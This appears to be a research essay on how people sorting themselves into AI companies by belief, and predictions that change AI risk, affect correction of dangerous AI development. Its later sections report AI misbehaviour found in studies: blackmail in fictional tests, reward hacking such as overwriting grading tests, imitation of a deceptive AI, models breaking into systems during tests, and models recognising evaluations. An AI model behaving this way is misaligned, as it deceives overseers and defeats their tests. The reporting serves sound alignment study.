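In Gieczewski and Kosterina's main example, the outside payoff is 1 per unit of time, the safe policy pays 1.725, and a good risky policy pays 6 on average, from six successes worth 1 each. Members discount the future at a rate of 6, and people's priors that the risky policy is good are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. People stay as long as they give it at least a one in six chance of being good, because a one in six chance of 6 is worth 1, the same as the outside payoff. At the start, the members are therefore those with priors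 above 17 per cent, and the median member's prior is 58 per cent.

Suppose no success has come in the time a good policy would take to produce one on average. The probability of this is about 0.37 if the policy is good and 1 if it is bad, so everyone's odds that the policy is good fall to about 37 per cent of what they were. The table, calculated with the model's formulas, shows what happens as the failures continue.

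| Successes a good policy would have produced on average | People who are still members | Deciding member's prior | Deciding member's belief now | The first deciding member's belief now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 1 | 65% | 68% | 43% | 34% |
| 2 | 40% | 80% | 35% | 16% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% | 31% | 7% |
| 5 | 3% | 98% | 29% | 1% |

With fixed membership, the same person would keep deciding and her belief would fall towards zero, as in the last column. When members can leave, the belief of the median member, who decides, falls only to 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The least optimistic member always has odds of 1 to 5, since anyone with lower odds has left. Once only people who started out nearly certain remain, the median member began with half as much doubt as the least optimistic one, so her odds are twice as high, at 2 to 5, or a probability of 2/7.

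At that belief, she still prefers to continue. If she could never leave, she could expect 2/7 of 6, or about 1.71, slightly less than the safe payoff of 1.725. But she can leave once her belief falls to one in six, collect the outside payoff, and return if the people who stayed have a success. This option adds about 0.18, making continuing worth about 1.89. She would stop only if her belief were below 25 per cent, and no deciding member's belief ever gets that low. So the option to leave removes opponents of the risky policy and makes the policy more attractive to those who remain, because they can leave later too.

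The organisation will therefore continue forever with a policy that never works. Anyone who was not completely certain at the start would consider this too long. If the first deciding member had kept control, she would have stopped once her belief that the policy works had fallen to about 17 per cent, roughly when a good policy would have produced two successes.

In Zollman's simulations, disagreement lasted when researchers had strong priors and saw few results. In this model, nobody is stubborn and everyone sees all the results. Their beliefs move closer together, but two organisations that start with different members may never agree.

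### What limits the result

The effect is stronger when people have good alternatives. In the example, the organisation persists for ever only if the outside payoff is above about 0.9. If the payoff is above about 1.27, it persists regardless of how priors are distributed, because opponents of the risky policy have so little reason to stay and argue. An organisation that cannot operate below a certain size will eventually have to stop, but steady recruitment can keep it going and hide the departures.

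In another version of the model, shareholders control the organisation and own its future profits, and this can correct the problem. As failures mount, the remaining optimists would have to hold more and more of a very risky stock. They will only do this if the price falls, and a low price attracts less optimistic investors, who gain a majority and end the experiment. The correction can fail if new investors keep arriving fast enough.

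*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Shareholders in the model correct a policy because it disappoints them, but frontier systems could be very profitable for years and still be dangerous, and much of the harm would fall on people who own no shares.

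In the basic model, a risky policy can give disappointing results but cannot cause disasters. Gieczewski and Kosterina also consider the opposite pattern, in which a risky policy brings steady benefits but, if it is bad, also causes damaging failures at random. As in the simplest version of Keller and Rady's model, people grow more optimistic until a first failure proves that the policy is bad. In Gieczewski and Kosterina's model, more cautious people also join the organisation before that failure, and everyone agrees to switch after it. No deciding member ever thinks the organisation has experimented for too long. It may experiment too little, because members who expect their successors to stop soon have less reason to continue.

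This is reassuring only if a failure is unmistakable and people survive it. People survived the July 2026 incident, but it was weak evidence about catastrophe. Gieczewski and Kosterina note that an organisation can again persist for ever when bad news is only suggestive.

Departures can hide the effect of such a warning. Suppose that people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe are evenly spread from zero upwards, and that nobody whose estimate is above 20 per cent will work at a certain company. The median estimate among employees is then 10 per cent. An incident doubles the odds that each person gives to catastrophe, so employees whose estimates were above about 11 per cent now pass 20 per cent and leave. Among those who stay, the median estimate rises from 5.6 to 10.5 per cent. If nobody had left, the company's median would have risen to 18 per cent. Anyone who surveyed the company before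 and after would think the incident had changed few people's minds, although it had nearly doubled most people's estimates.

### Do views differ between AI organisations?

People who build frontier systems do seem to think differently from other researchers, but not because they dismiss the danger. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at frontier companies that this automation would lead to explosive progress. Proposed explanations included strong believers choosing to join the companies, discussion among colleagues there, and the culture of academia. The sample was small and partly self-selected, since only 25 of the 182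 people invited agreed to take part, and only seven of those 25 worked at a frontier company at the time.

A much larger survey found no such divide, though it asked a different question. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, 3,718 researchers described what worried them most about AI. About 3 per cent mentioned existential risk, and the share was the same in academia and industry. However, most people in industry do not build frontier systems, and someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely may still name another worry first.

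Comparisons between the frontier companies rest on weaker evidence. In July 2026 employees of several companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatures on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic's staff, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's.

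These numbers fit the common view that Anthropic attracts worried people, but they are not shares of staff, and the companies differ greatly in size and in how many of their employees work on AI. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the statement, which probably made it easier to sign there. A signature also reveals little about a person's beliefs. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories' comments contradict one another.

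Views also differ within groups that outsiders take to be uniform. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven accepted to some degree the story that a misaligned AI system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Even so, some thought their field was too insular and had too little independent thought. McLean could not interview anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the range of views is probably wider.

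Who people work with affects whether they hear objections to their ideas, and co-authorship data record who works with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller) analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias. Five per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found little co-authorship between leading AI companies and universities, although researchers move between them.

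This is good evidence that the communities are separate, but it does not show that their members hold different beliefs about catastrophe. People also choose co-authors who share their methods or work in the same building.

### Who leaves and who stays

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but justified racing by expecting rivals to be less responsible. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies had already lost prominent people over safety. Coxon had also signed the July statement, so he had spoken up before he left.

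Many of the people who remain after such departures still think the danger is serious. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

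But in the week Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano returned to OpenAI as a board member. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment.

AI companies therefore do not seem to be driving out everyone who considers AI dangerous, but they may still be losing people who believe their own company should not be building it. Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger, but one left and the other stayed. In terms of the model, the disputed claim may be "it is better for the world if we build this than if we don't". A company could lose nearly everyone who doubts that claim and still be full of people who fear extinction. A survey only about the risk of catastrophe would not detect these departures.

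Competition could also explain why companies continue, without any sorting. Marks blames commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories of the July statement say no company can risk slowing down alone. The two explanations could be tested if every company could be sure that its rivals would slow down too. Companies driven by competition should then be willing to slow down, whereas many whose doubters have left would probably find other reasons to continue. So far nobody has been able to run this test.

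After their models broke into real computer systems during tests, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated. But Nolan also reports that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Such a pause shows that people inside a company can still change what it does for a while, but not that they could make it abandon its general course.

Employees can also use voice across company boundaries. In February 2026, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let its models be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). They were asking their own employers to adopt Anthropic's policy, without leaving to join Anthropic.

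### Selection, persuasion and pay

A single survey cannot show why employees at two companies differ in their views of risk. If the average employee puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent at one company and 30 per cent at the other, the companies may have attracted different people, or colleagues may have persuaded one another after they arrived. Pay may also have kept some people in jobs they would otherwise have left, or made them more willing to believe that their work is safe.

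Selection alone can produce large differences in views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event on AI risk at Harvard began, attendees surveyed gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 per cent. Some of the difference may come from changes in the wording and from more than two years of AI progress, but much of it probably reflects who chose to attend.

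Persuasion at work is harder to isolate. Marks's remark about senior staff could mean that people become more worried as they learn more about the technology, or that the company's earliest recruits, many of whom are now senior, were more worried than later ones from the start. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, and even then they would need to separate the influence of colleagues from the effect of evidence that everyone at the company had seen.

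High pay could make an organisation easier or harder to correct. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* estimates that an average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, so moving to a university can be very expensive. High pay may therefore keep doubters inside, where they can still object. Gieczewski and Kosterina suggest delaying part of people's pay to discourage exit. But someone who owns a large stake in a company also has a reason to hope it keeps building. And because rival AI companies pay well too, a researcher who dislikes one company's approach to safety can join another without giving up much pay. In the model, good alternatives like these make an organisation harder to correct.

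None of these studies followed employees from before they joined a company until after they left. A useful study would survey new recruits about AI risk before their first day, every year after that, and when they resign. It would also record what they could earn elsewhere. Differences on the first day would point to selection, while later changes in the same people would suggest persuasion or shared evidence. A public share sale would partly test the effect of pay, since many employees could then afford to leave. If the most worried among them resigned soon afterwards, money had probably kept them from leaving sooner.

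### What sorting is good for

Sorting also protects good ideas from people who would give up too early. In Gieczewski and Kosterina's example, the first deciding member would abandon a policy that had produced no successes by the time a good one would have produced about two on average. A good policy has a 14 per cent chance of producing none by then, so she might abandon it by mistake. The organisation whose doubters leave never makes this mistake. Gieczewski and Kosterina mention the biotechnology company Moderna, which in 2016 was struggling with ambitious projects and had lost some of its best people. Many who stayed were almost religiously devoted to its mission. A few years later, the company became famous for its COVID-19 vaccine.

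AI safety research grew up in a community of like-minded people. Transformer describes how most academics dismissed work on aligning powerful AI as a fringe interest until recently. Supporters of the work set up their own non-profit organisations, training programmes and online forums, where they could discuss details without defending the basic premise each time. The subject is now popular in university departments. People who know and trust one another can also share early results months before even a fast conference would publish them.

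Independent groups can also study things that a company might not want to publish. One former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. In a company like that, internal criticism can be weak even when nobody leaves.

Like-minded communities also have drawbacks. Transformer reports critics' complaints that some safety researchers rediscover methods that others already know. Other critics worry that a small group of authors who expect dangerous AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Many of the independent groups also depend on the same few donors, so their views may not be independent.

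In the model, people who leave take their outside payoff and have no further influence, but in reality they can still do good. Some build organisations that check the companies they came from. METR's founder and several of its researchers used to work at frontier companies, and a former OpenAI researcher now runs the Alignment Research Center. Others start competitors, as the former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic did, though this adds another organisation that can build on its own.

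Leaving can also inform the public. Axios reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views and became far more explosive when Hubinger backed it. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention in the following days, which grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Exit and voice made each other more effective here, whereas Hirschman's point was that exit can replace voice. Leaving freed Coxon to speak, and Hubinger was credible partly because he had stayed. But few resignations attract this much attention, and a company that loses its critics one by one may never face a public argument.

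The advantages of sorting people by their views probably outweigh the disadvantages for most groups that only do research. This is less likely to be true for a company that builds frontier AI systems, because its critics cannot prevent harm from those systems by leaving to work on something else.

A company could follow another of Gieczewski and Kosterina's suggestions and give extra weight to a minority that wants to change policy. Anthropic or OpenAI might let a third of its senior safety staff delay a release. Unlike penalties for leaving, this would not discourage people from founding independent organisations or speaking in public. But it would sometimes delay a safe system, and it would stop working if the company appointed only people who never objected.

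## What if beliefs about AI risk change the risk itself?

A company that lets worried employees delay a release may prevent an accident, and their worry will then look exaggerated. This could not happen in Zollman's bandit model, where beliefs never change an arm's success rate. Beliefs about AI risk lead people to take precautions, race or invest, and these actions change the probability people are trying to estimate.

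Some claims about AI do resemble claims about a bandit's arms. Whether a particular system would try to take control, given its training and where its developers released it, hardly depends on public opinion. But the overall probability of a catastrophe also depends on which systems people build and how carefully they build them, and those choices depend partly on how dangerous people think AI is.

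### Predictions that make themselves true or false

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a solvent bank that is rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour withdraw their money, the queues frighten others, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. A prediction about Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect the comet's orbit.

Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads to behaviour which makes it come true. One of his examples is two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each stockpiles weapons to defend itself, and the expectation of war helps to cause one. People who predicted the war can then cite it as proof that they were right from the beginning. Merton also mentions the opposite, a "suicidal" or self-defeating prophecy, which changes people's behaviour so that it does not come true.

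Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes telling self-fulfilling beliefs from accurate ones by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. Suppose a teacher expects a student to do well, and she does. Lower expectations would have led to a worse result if she succeeded because the teacher gave her more attention, but would have made no difference if she succeeded through talent alone. The teacher sees the same success either way, which is why people easily mistake a self-fulfilling belief for an accurate one, or the reverse.

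Investment can work similarly. Biggs describes bubbles in which money from later investors pays the returns of earlier ones, which attracts still more investors. A forecast of rapid AI progress can also attract money, which buys chips that speed up progress. Those chips keep working even after investors in a bubble are disappointed.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of predictions that influence the outcomes they are about, which it calls performative. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

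Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, and looks for the model with the smallest average error on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace this distribution with a function *D*, where *D*(θ) is the distribution of outcomes that results when people act on the predictions of a model θ. A model can then be good in two ways.

- It is stable if it is still the best model for the outcomes that result from acting on it. Someone who retrained it on those outcomes would get the same model back.
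- It is optimal if it has the smallest average error when we judge every model by the outcomes that the model itself produces.

The stable forecast and the forecast with the smallest error can differ, as one of the paper's examples shows with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time if the forecast is 50 per cent, and each extra point in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the chance of heads. The stable forecast is 63.3 per cent, because the coin then lands heads 63.3 per cent of the time. But a forecast of 70 per cent has a slightly smaller average squared error, 0.230 compared with 0.232, even though the coin then lands heads only 65 per cent of the time. A forecaster can improve her score by exaggerating because this makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

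A stable prediction can also be inaccurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods that search for stability arrive at the prediction with the largest error. Accuracy, in turn, doesn't show that a forecaster had no influence on the outcome. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a forecaster can shape outcomes while making predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true results.

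### A risk that nobody can state correctly

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20 per cent if organisations take no precautions and 2 per cent if they do, and they take precautions only when they believe the risk exceeds 10 per cent. If they all believe it is above 10 per cent, the risk will be 2 per cent, and if they all believe it is 10 per cent or lower, the risk will be 20 per cent. No prediction that they all believe can therefore be accurate, and organisations that keep correcting their beliefs will alternate between taking precautions and dropping them for ever.

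Updating beliefs more slowly does not solve this. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, describes methods that slow down retraining to prevent large jumps. If organisations moved their belief only a tenth of the way towards the actual risk each time, their belief would stay near 10 per cent, but the risk would still jump between 2 and 20 per cent.

Variety among organisations can help. Suppose the level of risk at which they take precautions varies evenly from 0 to 20 per cent, and the risk falls in proportion to the share of organisations taking them. A belief that the risk is 10.5 per cent is then stable, because it leads about 53 per cent of organisations to take precautions, which brings the risk to 10.5 per cent. Organisations that start with a different belief and keep correcting it will slowly approach this figure.

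If the levels vary only from 5 to 15 per cent, a belief of about 10.4 per cent is still stable, but organisations will not reach it by repeatedly revising their belief to match the resulting risk. A belief of 11 per cent produces a risk of 9.2 per cent, a belief of 9.2 per cent produces a risk of 12.4 per cent, and the swings grow until everyone's belief again alternates between 2 and 20 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Repeatedly retraining a predictive model leads to a stable result if outcomes respond weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error has certain mathematical properties, but otherwise the process may never settle.

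This is a fairly weak argument for keeping different views. The stable outcome leaves a risk of 10.5 per cent, whereas shared alarm would reduce it to 2 per cent as long as the alarm lasted. The example also assumes that each organisation's precautions remove an equal part of the risk. If one careless organisation is enough to cause a catastrophe, a mixture of careful and careless ones may be almost as dangerous as no precautions.

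### A race that depends on what rivals expect

Two organisations each decide whether to develop a system carefully or to race. The table shows the value of each outcome to the organisation making the decision.

| Its choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Develop carefully | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

These two organisations would both prefer to be careful and race only because they fear being left behind, whereas the competitors in Armstrong and colleagues' race model cut corners because they want to win. If an organisation thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, being careful is worth 10(1 − *p*) to it on average and racing is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, so racing is better when *p* is above one third.

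Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both organisations are careful and 30 per cent if both race. Each does what it expects the other to do, so an estimate of 5 per cent is right if both expect care, and an estimate of 30 per cent is right if both expect a race. A widely read report that raised each organisation's estimate of *p* from 20 to 40 per cent would be enough to start the race, which could later be taken as evidence that the report had predicted it.

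Biggs calls the general pattern reactive conflict, in which one side attacks because it believes the other is aggressive, and the other fights back. He counts something as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening. He excludes British drivers keeping to the left because they know they do it because other drivers do. Organisations that understood why they were racing would be like those drivers, knowing that they could all switch together but that none could safely switch alone.

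Alarm about AI can therefore have opposite effects. Fear of the technology encourages people to take precautions, and if these work, the alarm looks unfounded. Fear of rivals encourages them to race instead, which makes the alarm look justified. A warning that AI is dangerous and that a rival is rushing to build it gives readers a reason to take precautions and a reason to race.

### Evidence that precautions destroy

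Suppose a pessimist thinks an activity has a 20 per cent risk of disaster without precautions and 2 per cent with them, while an optimist thinks the risk is 2 per cent either way. If people take precautions, both expect a 2 per cent risk, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whatever happens, and even a thousand trials will not show who is right.

Trials without precautions would settle the matter fairly quickly. After ten trials without a disaster, someone who had given the pessimist's view a 50 per cent chance of being right would lower that to 12 per cent. But if the pessimist is right, the chance of getting through ten such trials without a disaster is 11 per cent.

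In the same way, withholding a system prevents evidence about its danger from appearing. If nobody releases it, neither those who feared it nor those who wanted to release it can show that they were right about its safety. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos may have prevented attacks, but there would be no record of them.

The argument over the year 2000 computer problem shows how long such a disagreement can last. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. The computer engineer Peter de Jager published the warning "Doomsday 2000" in 1993 and later testified before the US Congress and the Canadian parliament. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs. Canada's armed forces set aside 400 million dollars and mobilised more than 10,000 troops in case essential services failed.

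Very little went wrong. Some people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger, while many who had done the repairs replied that their work was the reason. Both explanations predict a quiet New Year.

A better argument for the sceptics was that countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared much less and also had few serious failures. This is the closest thing to a test of what would have happened without precautions, and it suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. But these countries may have relied less on old programs, and they could use software that suppliers had already repaired for customers abroad.

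Engineers could find out before the new year whether a program had the fault by setting the clock forward on a test machine. These tests showed that unrepaired programs would fail, but not how much damage all the failures together would do. AI researchers can similarly look for dangerous behaviour in simulated exercises, but an AI system, unlike a payroll program, might recognise the test and behave better during it.

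### Do texts about dangerous AI make AI systems worse?

Predictions about AI can also affect AI systems directly. Language models learn from text that includes science fiction, news and research papers about AI turning against people. A model might learn from this text how AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way. The researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), raised this possibility in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He thinks the mechanism is probably real, but in the Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* he called the problem "pretty hypothetical".

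In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four language models that differed mainly in what they read about AI. They filtered out most text about AI for one model. For two others, they added artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the training text, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave the models 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

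| Training text | Questions about situations in the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most material on AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The gloomy documents had a small effect on the questions they covered and none on others. The drop after filtering is stronger evidence that existing writing about AI does harm, although the filter also removed some favourable material. Good examples had by far the largest effect.

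The models then went through post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. The model trained on text about good behaviour kept most of its advantage. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to remove later. Their models were small, and choosing between two written options is very different from carrying out a long task.

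OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used some of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good behaviour, another on the same number about bad behaviour, and a third on neither, then trained all three to reason. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies differed as expected, but by less than in that study. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents did about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI tried only one kind of document and left out its usual safety training.

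Anthropic's results are more favourable to the idea. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, but did not demonstrate it. In the largest model, documents claiming that Claude often reward hacks raised the rate from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, while those claiming it never does lowered the rate to 3.5 per cent. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the increase in the most harmful behaviours, such as overwriting the tests that graded the model's work, but some milder effects remained.

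Later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models had blackmailed people in fictional tests in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think safety training had not prepared the models for such situations, so the models fell back on expectations from the text they were first trained on, most likely science fiction. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This is good evidence that such texts can improve behaviour, but much weaker evidence that science fiction caused the problem, because the training could have worked even if the cause was something else.

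The effect of training documents on a model's behaviour can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about choosing crews for trading ships, either by a set of fair rules or for maximum profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which the rules and profit favoured the same choice. A model trained on the documents about rules followed them 90 per cent of the time when the two later conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit, this fell to 13 per cent, although the model still discussed and endorsed the rules much as before. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar gap between belief and behaviour. Documents convinced a model that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour, but the model still became more broadly misaligned when it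 learned to hack.

These experiments give pessimists little reason to stop writing about their fears. Gloomy texts usually have small effects that later training weakens or removes, and developers can add better examples. Detailed research material may be a greater concern, because studying AI systems can make later ones harder to study. Transformer reports that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes imitated a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published experiments, until the company took further measures. It also reports that in some evaluations, Sonnet 4.5's outputs mentioned being tested in more than 80 per cent of runs, compared with less than 10 per cent for Sonnet 4. Redwood Research thought this was probably because the newer model's training had included such evaluations.

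### Judging optimists and pessimists by their record

When people act on forecasts, a good record does not show which forecaster they should have listened to. In the earlier example, the risk is 20 per cent without precautions and 2 per cent with them. Suppose a pessimist forecasts 20 per cent and an optimist forecasts 2 per cent. The table gives each forecaster's average squared error over many such cases, where lower is better.

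| Whom people believe | Actual risk | Pessimist's error | Optimist's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pessimist | 2% | 0.052 | 0.020 |
| The optimist | 20% | 0.160 | 0.192 |

The forecaster people believe ends up with the worse record. If people listen to the pessimist for years, the optimist will look like the better forecaster. If they then follow the optimist, the risk rises tenfold. In the racing example, however, the forecaster people believe turns out to be right.

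Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by conditioning their forecasts on a stated policy. A forecast of "20 per cent without these precautions and 2 per cent with them" remains correct whatever people decide. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, it describes the unchanging function *D*, not just one of the outcomes *D* can produce.

Conditional forecasts also show what people disagree about. Suppose two people accept that the risk is 20 per cent if organisations take no precautions and 2 per cent if they do. One is 95 per cent sure that organisations will take precautions, so her overall estimate of the risk is 2.9 per cent. The other puts the chance of precautions at only 10 per cent, so his estimate is 18.2 per cent. They agree about the technology and disagree only about what people will do, although their overall estimates make them sound like an optimist and a pessimist about AI. Her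 low estimate also depends on somebody taking the warnings seriously.

The policy has to be specific. "If every company has an outside group test its frontier systems before release" is much better than "if companies are careful", which is too vague to score. When racing matters, the forecast also has to state what rivals do.

Even then, simply comparing results under different policies can mislead, because people take more precautions where they see more danger. Suppose precautions cut the risk of disaster from 20 to 5 per cent for half of all systems and from 2 to 0.5 per cent for the rest. Developers take them for 90 per cent of the more dangerous systems and 10 per cent of the others. Disasters will follow about 4.6 per cent of releases with precautions and 3.8 per cent of those without, so precautions will look slightly harmful even though they cut the risk by three quarters for each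 system that gets them.

A useful conditional forecast is therefore about what would happen to the same systems under each policy. Researchers can check such forecasts when failure is harmless and they can try both policies, as Tice and colleagues did with training texts. For example, optimists and pessimists could predict how often a model will attack outsiders in a simulation before and after a remedy. But if a company withholds a dangerous system, nobody can score a forecast of what releasing it would have done. People then have to decide how far to trust a forecaster whose record comes from smaller failures.

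## Can organisations keep different views and still decide together?

Optimists and pessimists who can't settle whose forecasts to trust may still have to make a single decision about whether anyone releases a dangerous system. People can work on an idea without believing it, so those who talk until they agree can still do different work. The argument for keeping views apart makes a single decision look harmful because it is based on the assumption that people who agree will do the same work.

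### Believing an approach and working on it

In Zollman's simulations, a researcher always tests the method she thinks is better, so the community tests different methods only while its members disagree about which is better. Real scientists can also test theories they doubt. Coates's *Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?* gives the example of the geneticist T. H. Morgan, who opposed the chromosome theory of inheritance in the early 1900s. His laboratory tested the theory anyway, and the results eventually changed his mind.

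In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues used a bandit model that separates what researchers believe from how they choose what to work on. Groups of 3 to 12 researchers chose between methods with success rates of 0.501 and 0.5. Everyone saw all the results and learned what the others believed. In some groups, researchers ignored their colleagues' beliefs. In others, each researcher adopted the group's average estimate after every round, or kept her own estimate but held it less firmly, so that new results would move it further. The effect of these two adjustments depended on how researchers chose which method to test.

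| How researchers choose what to test | Does moving towards others' views harm the group? |
|---|---|
| Always the method that looks better | Yes, clearly |
| The method that looks better, but the other one 0.5% of the time | No |
| Their present method, until the other has looked better for 10 rounds | Yes, but less |
| Their present method, until the other has looked better for 50 rounds | Slightly |

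Suppose two researchers know that an old treatment works 50 per cent of the time. One thinks a new treatment works 52 per cent of the time and tests it, while the other thinks it works 46 per cent of the time and doesn't. If both adopt the average, 49 per cent, nobody tests the new treatment. A little exploration prevents this. If each researcher in a group of ten spends 0.5 per cent of rounds testing the less popular method, the group produces about 500 rounds' worth of tests of it over 10,000 rounds, whatever the group believes.

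Reluctance to switch also helps, but less reliably. With a delay of 50 rounds, groups of ten that moved towards one another's views found the better method in 93.1 per cent of runs, compared with 95.7 per cent for groups that ignored them. Agreement therefore does harm when nothing else keeps enough variety in the work, even if researchers do not always test their favourite method.

An optimistic research institute could therefore take pessimists' arguments seriously, become more worried, and still continue its line of research. It could also put a few people on a project that most of its staff expect to fail. Acting against its beliefs in this way would be reckless when deciding what to build. If ten organisations each had a 0.5 per cent chance per year of releasing a system they believed to be dangerous, just to learn from it, there would be a 39 per cent chance that at least one would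 do so within ten years.

### Who pays for unpopular work?

Researchers who doubt an approach need another reason to work on it, most obviously money. A funder can give most of its budget to the approaches that look best and reserve a smaller share for the rest. Teams with specialised equipment can't easily change direction, so those working on unpopular approaches may need long grants. They may also deserve extra pay, since they are less likely to get credit for a discovery. When reviewers disagree about which proposals are promising, as they surely would about AI risk, a funder can reject the bad ones and choose among the rest by lottery.

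When a field stays split, some people spend their time on worse methods, and companies can exploit the disagreement. Tobacco companies paid for research on asbestos partly to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. A funder can reduce a grant when evidence builds up against an approach, but an organisation whose staff joined because they share a view will probably find it much harder to wind itself down.

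Many AI safety groups share the same few donors, which makes coordination easy. But it also means that one donor's mistake can affect much of the field, which is another argument for lotteries.

Funders have little influence over the companies that build frontier systems. These companies can read everyone else's research while keeping their own secret. In bandit simulations, a small group that does this tends to learn the truth more often than the others, because the others receive less evidence and so explore for longer, and only the secretive group sees all the results. A law could require companies to publish their safety research after a fixed delay. It would have to exempt results that mainly help rivals build more capable systems, and companies would no doubt try to stretch the exemption.

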